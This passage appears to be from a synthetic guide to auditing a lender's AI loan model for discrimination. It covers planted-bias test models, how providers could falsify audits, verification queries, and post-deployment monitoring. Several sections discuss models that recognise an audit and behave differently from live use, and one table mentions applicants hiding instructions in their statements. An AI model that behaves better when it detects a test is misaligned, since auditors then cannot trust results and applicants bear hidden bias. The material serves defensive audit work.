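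Damage can also make a bias easier to find. In another set of models, training on documents left such clear traces in the activations that a simple reading of them revealed the documents' topic. A white-box tool would seem effective on those models but might fail on one that had learned the same bias from ordinary data.

The medical models show that the effect can go in either direction. Race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about their bias in their reasoning and activations. Gender-biased models that kept more of their general conversational ability revealed less about their bias in their activations. These are correlations, so something else the training changed could explain them.

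To limit the damage, the researchers blended each biased model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

The blended model is fully biased at q = 1 and identical to the original at q = 0. In one age-biased model, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at full strength, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or lower. Over the whole range, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original's. Blending can therefore restore much of the lost accuracy before it removes the bias.

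If Larkfield's auditor plants a bias in the model to check the test, the auditor should make several biased copies using different training methods. The auditor should confirm that each copy still handles ordinary applications and writes normal explanations, then report the detection rate for each training method, because an average could hide a type of model that the test nearly always misses.

### A procedure for the auditor

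Larkfield's auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Build the test from real applications, as for the matched cases. Keep the spelling mistakes, missing fields and odd formatting, and send the files through the usual software at the pace of normal business. Larkfield's staff need to know which files are tests, so that nobody issues a loan to an invented person, but nothing in the file should tell the model.
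2. Compare test behaviour with live behaviour. Resubmit past applications unchanged and compare the answers with the logged ones, then run the matched cases both in ordinary form and with a note that says they are a test.
3. Check for recognition in a separate session. Asking during the test could itself change the decision.
4. Report recognition beside the bias result, for each version of the test.

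#### Comparing test and live decisions

Suppose the log shows that the model approved 450 of 1,000 Black applicants. The auditor resubmits the same files to the same version of the model through the test account, and the model approves 520. Resubmitting files through the ordinary channel changes about 40 decisions in 1,000, so chance alone would rarely produce a net change of more than about 12. A net change of 70 means something differs between the test and real use. The model may be recognising the test, but the test account may also have different settings, or the provider may be treating that account differently. The auditor should compare the settings first.

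For the matched cases, the quantity of interest is the change in the gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 pairs marked as a test give a gap of 1.0 point, with 60 pairs splitting, and the same pairs in ordinary form give a gap of 5.0 points, with 110 splitting. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(60 + 110) / 1,000 = 1.3 points

The difference of 4.0 points is about three times its standard error, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points. Because the runs share the same applications, the auditor can do better still by calculating the change for each application and using the spread of those changes to estimate the standard error. If both runs are equally noisy, detecting a difference between two gaps takes about twice as many pairs in each run as detecting a single gap of the same size.

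The note could also change decisions simply by adding text. To check for this, a third run should use Garg and colleagues' control, a note of similar length about something unrelated, such as routine logging. If that run also gives a gap near 1 point, the word "test" didn't cause the change.

#### Measuring recognition

In the separate session, the auditor shows the model finished transcripts, some from the test and some from real applicants, and asks where each came from. The same model should have written the answers in both sets, to avoid the error that Li and colleagues found. The auditor tries a range of questions on about a fifth of the transcripts, then uses the questions that work best for this model on the rest. At least one question should be open-ended, such as "What is this request for?", to avoid leading the model.

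The auditor also searches the explanations from the original run for unprompted remarks about being tested, and records whether each one refers to a test of fairness, a test of ability or an unspecified test. Comparing the runs is more reliable than comparing the gap in files with such remarks to the gap in files without them, because those two sets of files will differ in other ways, as the harmful requests did.

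With white-box access, the auditor can also suppress the activations linked to recognition and measure the gap again. Feng and colleagues' results show why this needs two checks. The auditor can suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, and count refusals to see whether the change has affected anything besides recognition.

#### Reporting the result

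A summary for Larkfield might look like this:

| | Marked as a test | Ordinary form |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap between matched applicants | 1.0 point | 5.0 points |
| Recognition, compared with real files (AUROC) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Explanations that mention a test | 6% | 0.2% |

The auditor should report the 5.0-point gap as the main result, because the model was much worse at telling those files from real ones. An AUROC of 0.61 is still above chance, so the gap for real applicants could be somewhat different. If both gaps had been 1.0 point despite the difference in recognition, that would be fair evidence that recognition doesn't affect these decisions, as long as the test was large enough to detect a change that matters.

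If the auditor can't produce files that pass for real, perhaps because privacy rules prevent the use of genuine applications, the report should give the recognition score and say that the gap between matched cases may not hold in real use. The logged decisions are then the better guide to the size of the disparity, and the matched cases are mainly useful for suggesting its cause.

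## Making audits harder for the provider to falsify

In 2024, Japanese regulators worried about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram monitored them by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads on both platforms. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (31 December 2025) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to keep journalists, regulators and investigators from finding such ads. After a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

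Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Meta did delete the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, which protected people from those ads. But the searches could show how common scams were only if their results were a fair sample of all ads, and they stopped being one when Meta used the searches to decide what to delete.

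Larkfield's auditor would have the same problem if the provider recognised the test account and gave it better answers than real applicants get. The difference needn't be deliberate. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta had shared with them, and that a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. A test account with out-of-date settings could mislead an auditor as badly as a dishonest provider could.

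### How few answers it takes

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated the minimum number of answers that would have to change for an unfair system to pass. They measure fairness by equal selection rates:

changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, changing one answer moves that group's selection rate by half a percentage point. If Larkfield's true gap is 15 points and the auditor permits 5, hiding the other 10 takes 20 changed answers, or 5% of the total.

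An audit is easier to falsify when the groups are unequal in size. If only 40 of the 400 people belong to the smaller group, each of their answers counts for 2.5 points, and four changes could hide the same 10 points. The auditor can prevent this by sampling equal numbers from each group. A bigger test is also harder to falsify. The matched-case test of 1,000 pairs has 1,000 files in each group, so hiding 5 points would take at least 50 changed answers.

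### Verification queries

A verification query is an audit question whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. The auditor mixes some of these with the other questions and checks whether the provider's answers match. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a provider that has changed some answers:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider has changed, k is the number of verification queries, and q is the probability that the provider can't tell a verification query from the other questions. The fraction m/n is the chance that any one answer is false, and raising the bracket to the power k gives the chance that no verification query detects a false answer.

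With 400 questions, 50 verification queries and q = 1, the auditor would catch two changed answers about 22% of the time and 20 changed answers about 92% of the time. If the provider could recognise half of the verification queries (q = 0.5), the chance of catching 20 changed answers would fall to about 72%. Changes to only a few answers are hard to catch with any reasonable number of verification queries. To have a 95% chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions.

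Under the formula, a single mismatch counts as proof, which makes sense only if the system always gives the same answer to the same question. Resubmitting Larkfield's files through the ordinary channel changes about 40 decisions in 1,000 by chance. At that rate, auditing an honest provider with 50 verification queries would produce about two mismatches on average, and at least one in about 87% of audits. The auditor should therefore pick files that got the same decision on, say, ten ordinary runs. These will mostly be clear-cut cases, so it's also worth running some borderline files many times through both the ordinary channel and the test account and comparing the approval rates.

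### Six defences compared

Verification queries depend on the auditor knowing the true answers and the provider not recognising the questions. The other defences either help meet one of these conditions or rely on something other than trust in the provider.

| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced queries through the public or ordinary service | The provider can't recognise or predict them | Permission to test without notice |
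| Comparison with a second data source | The provider doesn't control that source | Obtaining and matching records |
| Prior knowledge of correct answers | The provider doesn't know what the auditor knows | Collecting reliable cases in private |
| Questions hidden in a larger set | The larger set resembles real cases | The provider must answer the whole set |
| Cryptographic proof of which model answered | The proof also covers live decisions | The provider's cooperation and a lot of computing |
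| Checks on colluding auditors | Most auditors are honest | Several auditors and repeated rounds |

For Larkfield, the first two are probably the most worthwhile, because the lender already controls the channel that real applications go through and keeps its own logs. A regulator that can impose a procedure on an uncooperative provider has more reason to use the cryptographic methods.

### Unannounced queries and second sources

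Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that auditors usually have to notify a company before a regulatory audit. They assume the worst case, in which the provider receives every question at once and knows they all come from the auditor. Sending questions one at a time through the ordinary service makes falsification harder because the provider has to answer each one before seeing the rest. It also lets the auditor use early answers to choose later questions.

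A provider can prepare for unannounced tests if it can predict the questions. Meta worked out what the Japanese regulators were likely to type when they searched a public library. Larkfield's auditor should therefore draw test files at random from a wide range of realistic applications. The auditor doesn't need to tell the provider which files are tests, as long as the contract allows testing without notice.

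A second source can show whether the test answers match what real applicants received. For example, the test account approved 70 more of the same files than Larkfield's log recorded. Larkfield kept that log itself, which makes it much stronger evidence than a log from the provider, who would then control both sets of answers. An outside auditor without access to Larkfield's records could ask applicants for their decision letters, though people who volunteer may not be typical.

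The data a platform shares with researchers through official access may not reflect what its users experience, so it isn't necessarily a reliable second source. Godinot and colleagues cite studies of TikTok's research interface as evidence of this problem.

### Knowing the correct answers in advance

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which answers the system gave real applicants but does know which answers would have been correct. For instance, the auditor might have another lender's records of which borrowers repaid. If the provider's answers disagree with these records much more often than honest answers would, the provider may have falsified them.

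Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this works only if the records are secret from the provider. A provider that knows them can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset gives no protection. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between groups, because making the provider's answers more equal then doesn't move them away from the correct ones.

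The biggest practical problem is that honest models also make mistakes. In the experiments, they were wrong roughly 10% to 20% of the time. Suppose an honest loan model is wrong on 80 of 400 files. If someone changed 20 of its answers at random, about 16 correct answers would become wrong and four wrong ones would become correct, bringing the total to about 92 errors. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 8, so 92 errors wouldn't look very suspicious.

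In those experiments, which used photographs of celebrities and US census records, altered answers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set a limit on errors, based on the best accuracy they could achieve, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. The gap that a provider could hide without exceeding the limit shrank to zero in only one of the four cases, which was judging whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so Larkfield's auditor shouldn't rely on this method alone.

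### Hiding the questions in a larger set

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose lets the auditor collect answers without revealing which ones it has collected. For Larkfield it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a set of 2,000 applications. Either side can propose files and ask for additions or removals.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a numbered table.
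3. The provider sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the table, a short code calculated from its contents. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the answers, but the provider can't change the table later without the auditor finding out.
4. The auditor secretly picks 400 files at random, including some verification queries.
5. The auditor retrieves those 400 answers using encrypted requests, which the provider can process but can't read.
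6. The auditor checks that the answers came from the fingerprinted table, compares the verification queries with their true answers, and calculates the gap.

In step 5, the auditor retrieves one answer from the table without the provider learning which one. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "approve", and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends four numbers, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The provider multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds up the results: 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. That total is the third answer. In the real protocol, the auditor first encrypts the four numbers using a method that still allows multiplication and addition, so the provider can do the arithmetic without knowing where the 1 is. Only the auditor can decrypt the total.

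The auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the provider reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. Godinot and colleagues measured retrieval at about a thousandth of a second per request, excluding the initial setup, on a table large enough for roughly a million yes-or-no answers. For a language model, most of the extra computation comes from answering 2,000 applications instead of 400.

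#### How much hiding helps

A provider that can't see which questions count has to give enough false answers to reduce the gap across the whole set. This takes five times as many false answers, but the set is also five times larger, so the share of false answers doesn't change. The chance of detection depends on that share. The table assumes equal groups, a true gap of 15 points, a permitted gap of 5, and 50 verification queries that the provider can't recognise.

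| Audit | Gap after the changes | Changed answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 visible questions | 5 points | 20 (5%) | 92% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | 5 points | 100 (5%) | 92% |
| 400 hidden among 2,000 | 0 points | 150 (7.5%) | 98% |

The audit is harder to falsify because the auditor chooses the files at random. If the gap across all 2,000 files were exactly at the 5-point limit, the gap in the auditor's 400 files would exceed the limit about half the time, and the provider would fail. To pass more reliably, the provider would have to make more changes, which would raise the chance of detection.

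The same randomness can hurt honest providers. If a system approves both groups at the same rate of about 50%, a sample of 200 people per group would still show a gap above 5 percentage points about a quarter of the time. An auditor with a 5-point limit needs a larger sample, or a rule that allows for sampling error.

In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases when there were few verification queries. With 50 of these queries, it rose from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in predictions of reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for gender gaps in predictions of credit-card default. These comparisons favor the protocol because they assume that the provider hides half of the gap in the ordinary audit but all of it in the hidden one, which by itself doubles the share of changed answers. The formula for the hidden audit also gives a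 number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, but fewer might work.

The protocol fixes the answers before the auditor chooses among them, but it doesn't show that they came from the model that serves real applicants. The provider knows that all 2,000 files belong to an audit. Verification queries are therefore essential to the method.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can also address this remaining problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider would first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then attach to each answer a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. If Larkfield's live decisions carried the same kind of proof, the auditor could confirm that one model had handled both the test and the real applications.

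Godinot and colleagues list several such systems. One proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly, though a decision tree is far simpler than a language model. Another certifies fairness on the data a model receives in actual use, which is closer to what Larkfield needs. These methods offer strong guarantees, but they need the provider to take part and can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware is an alternative. A protected part of a chip runs the model and confirms which program it is running, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

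The proof has to cover everything that affects Larkfield's decision, including the weights, the prompt, the settings and any rules applied to the model's answer. An auditor with white-box access can run the model on its own computers and prevent anyone from swapping the answers, but the auditor still needs evidence that Larkfield uses the same weights and settings.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a company could do by passing an audit and then deploying a different model that agreed with the first only on the tested cases. In the worst case, the gap could grow by at least:

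(N − B) / size of the larger group

B is the number of people the auditor checked, and N is the number of people for whom reversing the system's decision would widen the gap. At Larkfield, N is 850 (the 400 white applicants the system refused and the 450 Black applicants it approved). Even if the auditor chose the best 400 people to check, the gap could still grow by (850 − 400) / 1,000, or 45 percentage points.

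This limit on what an audit can guarantee describes a worst case. It assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions and wants the largest possible gap, which would make little business sense for a lender. In tests with a simple statistical model on data about reoffending, the possible increase was very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. A language model is more flexible, so its risk could be higher. Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no black-box strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random.

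### When an auditor is colluding

These defences all assume that the auditor is honest. AuditIndependence and pay affect whether that is true, but statistical checks can also help when several auditors work together. Auditors might work together because each holds only a small set of sensitive cases, as hospitals and employers often do.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which each auditor keeps its cases private and shares only four counts: how many people it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up the auditors' counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions that one auditor would find with all the cases. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different figure, because some auditors may have tested only a few people from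 one group.

A few false reports can badly distort an estimate that combines reports from many auditors. In one test, a language model flagged comments mentioning Muslims as toxic about 23 percentage points more often than comments mentioning Christians. Twenty honest auditors, each reporting once, would have found this gap, but adding two dishonest auditors was enough to bring the estimate below the 5-point limit.

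The obvious remedy is to ignore auditors whose results look unusual, but an honest hospital with unusual patients would also be excluded. The proposed system compares each auditor with its own past instead. Everyone tests a fixed number of cases per round, which limits the influence of any one report. Suppose an auditor's earlier reports show a 40% approval rate for one group. Its next 150 cases from that group should include about 60 approvals, with a standard deviation of 6. If it reports 90, the result is 5 standard deviations away from what its own history predicts. The system makes the same comparison for the other group's approval rate and for the mix of groups, takes the largest deviation S, and gives the new report this weight:

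weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

A report 1 standard deviation away counts for a quarter of its full value, and a report 5 away counts for 1/36.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. Without any defence, unfair versions of the task passed in 97% of audits. Taking the median of the auditors' results cut this to 24%, and the new system cut it to 3%. When 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, the two tasks with large gaps still never passed, but the task with a gap of 6.3 points, just over the limit, passed 20% of the time.

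These results depend on favourable conditions. Someone has to approve every auditor in advance, so that one person can't join under several names. The dishonest auditors in the tests didn't coordinate with each other, and the provider treated audit questions like ordinary traffic. The system also works by detecting inconsistency, so it protects less well against an auditor whose false reports are consistent. Where there is only one auditor, like Larkfield's, a second firm could repeat a random part of the test and compare the individual answers.

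### What these defences can't establish

An auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone who caused it or why. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should save the raw answers, rule out a difference in version or settings, and repeat the comparison.

Genuine answers can also mislead auditors. If the model recognises a test and behaves differently, a cryptographic proof will still correctly confirm that the right model answered, but the answers won't show how it behaves outside the test. If the agreed set of 2,000 applications contains few borderline cases or none from Spanish speakers, passing is weak evidence of how the system treats those applicants.

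None of these defences can show that the auditor chose the right test. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed every check in this section while its provider answered every question honestly.

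## Testing again after deployment and after every change

Even if Larkfield's system passes every test in January, the results may be out of date by June, and possibly nobody at Larkfield will have noticed.

The provider may have updated the model, or Larkfield may have changed the prompt or the approval threshold. If 3% of white applicants and 9% of Black applicants score between the old threshold and a stricter new one, the change widens the approval gap by 6 points even though the model is the same. For this reason, Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and permissions.

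Even rewording a question can change how a model's advice differs between demographic groups. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on salary and pricing advice for Indian technology workers, changing one demographic detail at a time. The researchers put each question in two or three wordings and ranked the groups by the figures the models gave. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the worst match between two wordings averaged only about 0.3.

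The applicants can change too, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out that the system's past decisions may be part of the reason. If Larkfield refuses most people from one district, their neighbours may stop applying. Staff habits also shift. By June, loan officers who read the model's reasons carefully in January may be approving its answers without reading the reasons.

### What to monitor

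Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the problem for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to Larkfield.

| Category | Question | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The approval gap on matched cases |
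| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether Spanish applications fail to load more often |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often loan officers overrule the model |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Whether applicants hide instructions in their statements |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether the records meet state requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Whether one group bears most of the wrong refusals |

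Discrimination comes up most directly under large-scale impacts, where workshop participants asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. It has no category of its own, so an auditor also has to compare groups in the other categories. If a system works 99% of the time, most of its failures could still affect people who apply in Spanish.

The NIST document records problems and doesn't set a standard, so a vendor can't sensibly claim to comply with it. Many of the problems are basic questions from participants, such as how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger action, how often to test, and who has to fix a fault. The document also lists the problem of systems that behave differently when monitored.

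Correct answers also arrive late or never. Larkfield counts a loan as repaid if the borrower misses no payment for two years, so it won't know the true-positive rate for June's decisions until two years later. By then, the provider may have replaced the model several times. Monthly monitoring therefore has to rely mainly on selection rates and matched cases. Early missed payments can serve as a warning, but someone has to check later that they predicted the two-year result equally well for each group.

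### A monitoring plan for Larkfield

No single source of evidence covers all the ways a result can expire, so the auditor combines four.

| Evidence | When | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of 1,000 matched pairs | Monthly and after every change | Changes in the model, prompt or settings | New kinds of applicants, or a system tuned to the set |
| Fresh, secret matched pairs | 20 a day | The same changes, and tuning to the fixed set | Small gaps, for several weeks |
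| Live decision records | Monthly | Changes in applicants or staff behaviour | The cause of a gap |
| Complaints | As they arrive | Harms nobody thought to test | People who don't know they have a complaint |

The fixed set has to stay identical so that the auditor can tell a change in the system from a change in the test. But a provider that sees the same cases every month may train the model on them, perhaps without meaning to. The auditor therefore builds the fresh pairs from recent applications and discards them after use.

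Comparing the sources helps to locate a fault. If the gap jumps in both sets of matched pairs, the model, prompt or settings have probably changed. If it shrinks in the fixed set but not in the fresh one, someone may have tuned the system to the fixed cases. If it stays the same in both sets but widens in live decisions, the auditor should look at who is applying and what the loan officers are doing.

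Complaints are useful leads. If several people complain after changing their surnames, for example, the auditor can build matched cases with and without a change of name. But complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a harm if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. A refused applicant also has no way to see that someone with the same finances got a loan.

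The plan should also name the events that trigger a full retest:

- a new version of the model, or a change to its safety filters
- an edit to the prompt, the threshold or the information the model receives
- a new loan product, language or region
- a shift in the mix of applicants, or in how often staff overrule the model, beyond a limit set in advance
- an alarm from the fresh pairs, or a complaint that the auditor has confirmed

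Nobody has settled which edits are too small to need testing. A reasonable compromise is to run the fixed set after every edit and the full test after any edit that could affect a decision. The contract should require the provider to announce updates, though the daily pairs offer some protection if it doesn't.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Monthly tests have the same problem as tests of many jobs at once. If the auditor tests a fair system on new data every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

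1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

If a system that does not discriminate is tested every month on that month's data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% over a year and 95% over five years. If each month's test instead covers all the data since January, the results overlap and the chance for the year is closer to 20%, but it keeps rising for as long as the monitoring continues. A team that has investigated several false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

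A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would cover a year of monthly testing, but monitoring has no fixed end. Halving the threshold with each test could keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. But by the twelfth month the p-value would have to be below about 0.00001, and the test would miss almost everything.

Waiting for the monthly test can also harm applicants. Larkfield gets about 333 applications a month from Black applicants. If an update causes the system to refuse an extra 5% of them starting the day after a test, about 17 more people will be refused a loan before the next test.

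### Testing by betting

Sequential tests let the auditor check after every case and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one that works like a gambling game. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. After each pair of cases:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × difference)

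For Larkfield's matched pairs, the difference is +1 if the model approves only the white-named version, −1 if it approves only the Black-named version, and 0 if both get the same answer. With a bet of 0.2, the game might begin like this:

| Pair | Approved | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 1.0 | $1.00 |
| 2 | White-named only | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 3 | White-named only | 1.2 | $1.44 |
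| 4 | Black-named only | 0.8 | $1.15 |
| 5 | White-named only | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches $20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the name makes no difference, a split is equally likely to go either way, so the gambler's wealth is as likely to be multiplied by 1.2 as by 0.8 and stays the same on average. A gambler who reached $20 more than one time in 20, and stopped there, would finish with more than $1 on average. That can't happen in a fair game, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

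This freedom means the test needs somewhat more evidence to raise an alarm. In the earlier matched-case example, with a 2-point gap and a p-value of about 0.01, the gambler would end up with about $17, just short of the amount that triggers an alarm.

Larger gaps show up much sooner. At 20 pairs a day, the test would typically take about 53 days to detect that 2-point gap. If an update produced a 10-point gap, with 150 splits in every 1,000 pairs favouring white names and 50 favouring Black names, the alarm would typically sound after about 185 pairs, or nine days.

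#### Adapting the bet

This simple version detects a gap in only one direction. To cover both, the auditor splits the stake between two games with opposite bets, and the alarm sounds when either share has grown 40-fold. The auditor can also ignore gaps below a tolerance, such as Larkfield's 5 points, by subtracting 0.05 from the difference in each game. This slows detection when the true gap is close to the tolerance. With a bet of 0.2 and the two-way alarm, finding the 10-point gap would take about 590 pairs with the tolerance and about 230 without it.

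A fixed bet also loses money during a long fair period. If 60 pairs in every 1,000 split evenly, the gambler would typically have about a fifth of a cent left after 5,000 pairs. A 10-point gap that opened then would take about 560 pairs to detect, compared with 185 at the start. Chugg and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the bet after each result, keeping it small while there is little sign of a gap. Larkfield could also restart the game after each announced update, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

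Researchers compared the betting test with ordinary tests repeated on each new batch of data, using data on credit default, the US census and health insurance. The ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only when they raised false alarms around half the time or more. When their threshold was halved after each test, they were slower than the betting test. The betting test also kept its guaranteed error rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

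The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes after a few weeks. More generally, *Algorithmic Fairness* finds that a monitor can assess a finite run of decisions without assumptions about how the world changes, but cannot do so for an endless run.

Some related methods test only for harmful changes. If Larkfield starts advertising to students, its mix of applicants will change a lot, and a monitor that reacts to any change will raise an alarm even if nobody is worse off. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), researchers have not yet used these sequential methods to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence to keep a system running.

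### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tested a system for bias, corrected the bias it found, and then found a different one in live use. The system, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation, a task that caseworkers had done by hand. The city gave the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

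The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit someone's home, so the city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It measured this with:

false-positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

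(The false-positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who shouldn't have been flagged.) In a first trial, staff re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate.

| Who screened | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
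|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before launch | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, live | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the rest. Most of the gap disappeared. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

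The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened this gap. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

During the pilot in the summer of 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

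Chance may explain some of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 18 more women than men were wrongly flagged, with a z-score of only 1.4. A pilot this small would leave the same uncertainty about a finding of no bias. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

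In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing, but the team couldn't say definitively that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract. It then returned to the caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was reasonable, since mistakes meant intrusive investigations, but the city had no evidence that the old process was fairer.

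### When monitoring finds a problem

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, or who could act on it. Larkfield should decide both before launch.

1. Pause. A named person can suspend the system without waiting for proof of the cause. Larkfield returns to the last version that passed or hands decisions to loan officers, whose own disparities the auditor should already have measured.
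2. Correct. The auditor saves the faulty version and its records, then finds out whether the gap comes from the model, the prompt, the threshold or the staff. Lowering the threshold to hide a fault in the model could approve loans that people can't repay.
3. Retest. The auditor tests every group in the plan, including those the correction wasn't meant to help.
4. Notify. Larkfield tells the people affected and offers them a new decision.

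Amsterdam's experience suggests adding a stage to the retest, in which the corrected system first scores new applications without its scores affecting decisions. The city did something similar with its original model, but it moved the corrected one straight from tests on earlier applications to a pilot with real consequences. A few months of this extra testing might have revealed the new bias before it affected anyone.

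Larkfield can notify affected applicants more easily if it has logged which version of the system made each decision. Suppose a faulty update went live 30 days before the alarm and led the system to refuse loans to about 17 Black applicants it would otherwise have approved. Larkfield can't easily tell which 17, because the same applications might have had different outcomes by chance, so it should write to everyone the system refused in those 30 days and offer to reconsider their applications. At its usual approval rates, that would be roughly 320 Black and white applicants.

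### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Nair and colleagues tested this with their salary questions by asking the models to ensure that their responses were "fair and unbiased". They measured the average percentage difference between salary estimates for people who were identical except for their group.

In English, the instruction reduced the difference in seven of the nine models. It fell most in Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, from 46.8% to 34.9%. The difference grew in GLM 5.1 and rose very slightly in DeepSeek V3.2. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it fell in every model except GLM 5.1.

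Some of the improvement may reflect steadier answers rather than less bias, because the measure ignores direction and Sarvam's ranking of the groups varied a lot between questions. The experiment also covered only one sentence and one kind of question. In the hiring study described earlier, Karvonen and Marks found large gaps even though their prompts told models not to discriminate. Larkfield can try such an instruction, but adding it changes the prompt and requires the same retest as any other change.

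### Whether human reviewers catch biased recommendations

Many deployers rely on staff to catch what testing misses. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they weren't simply obeying it, but they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one.

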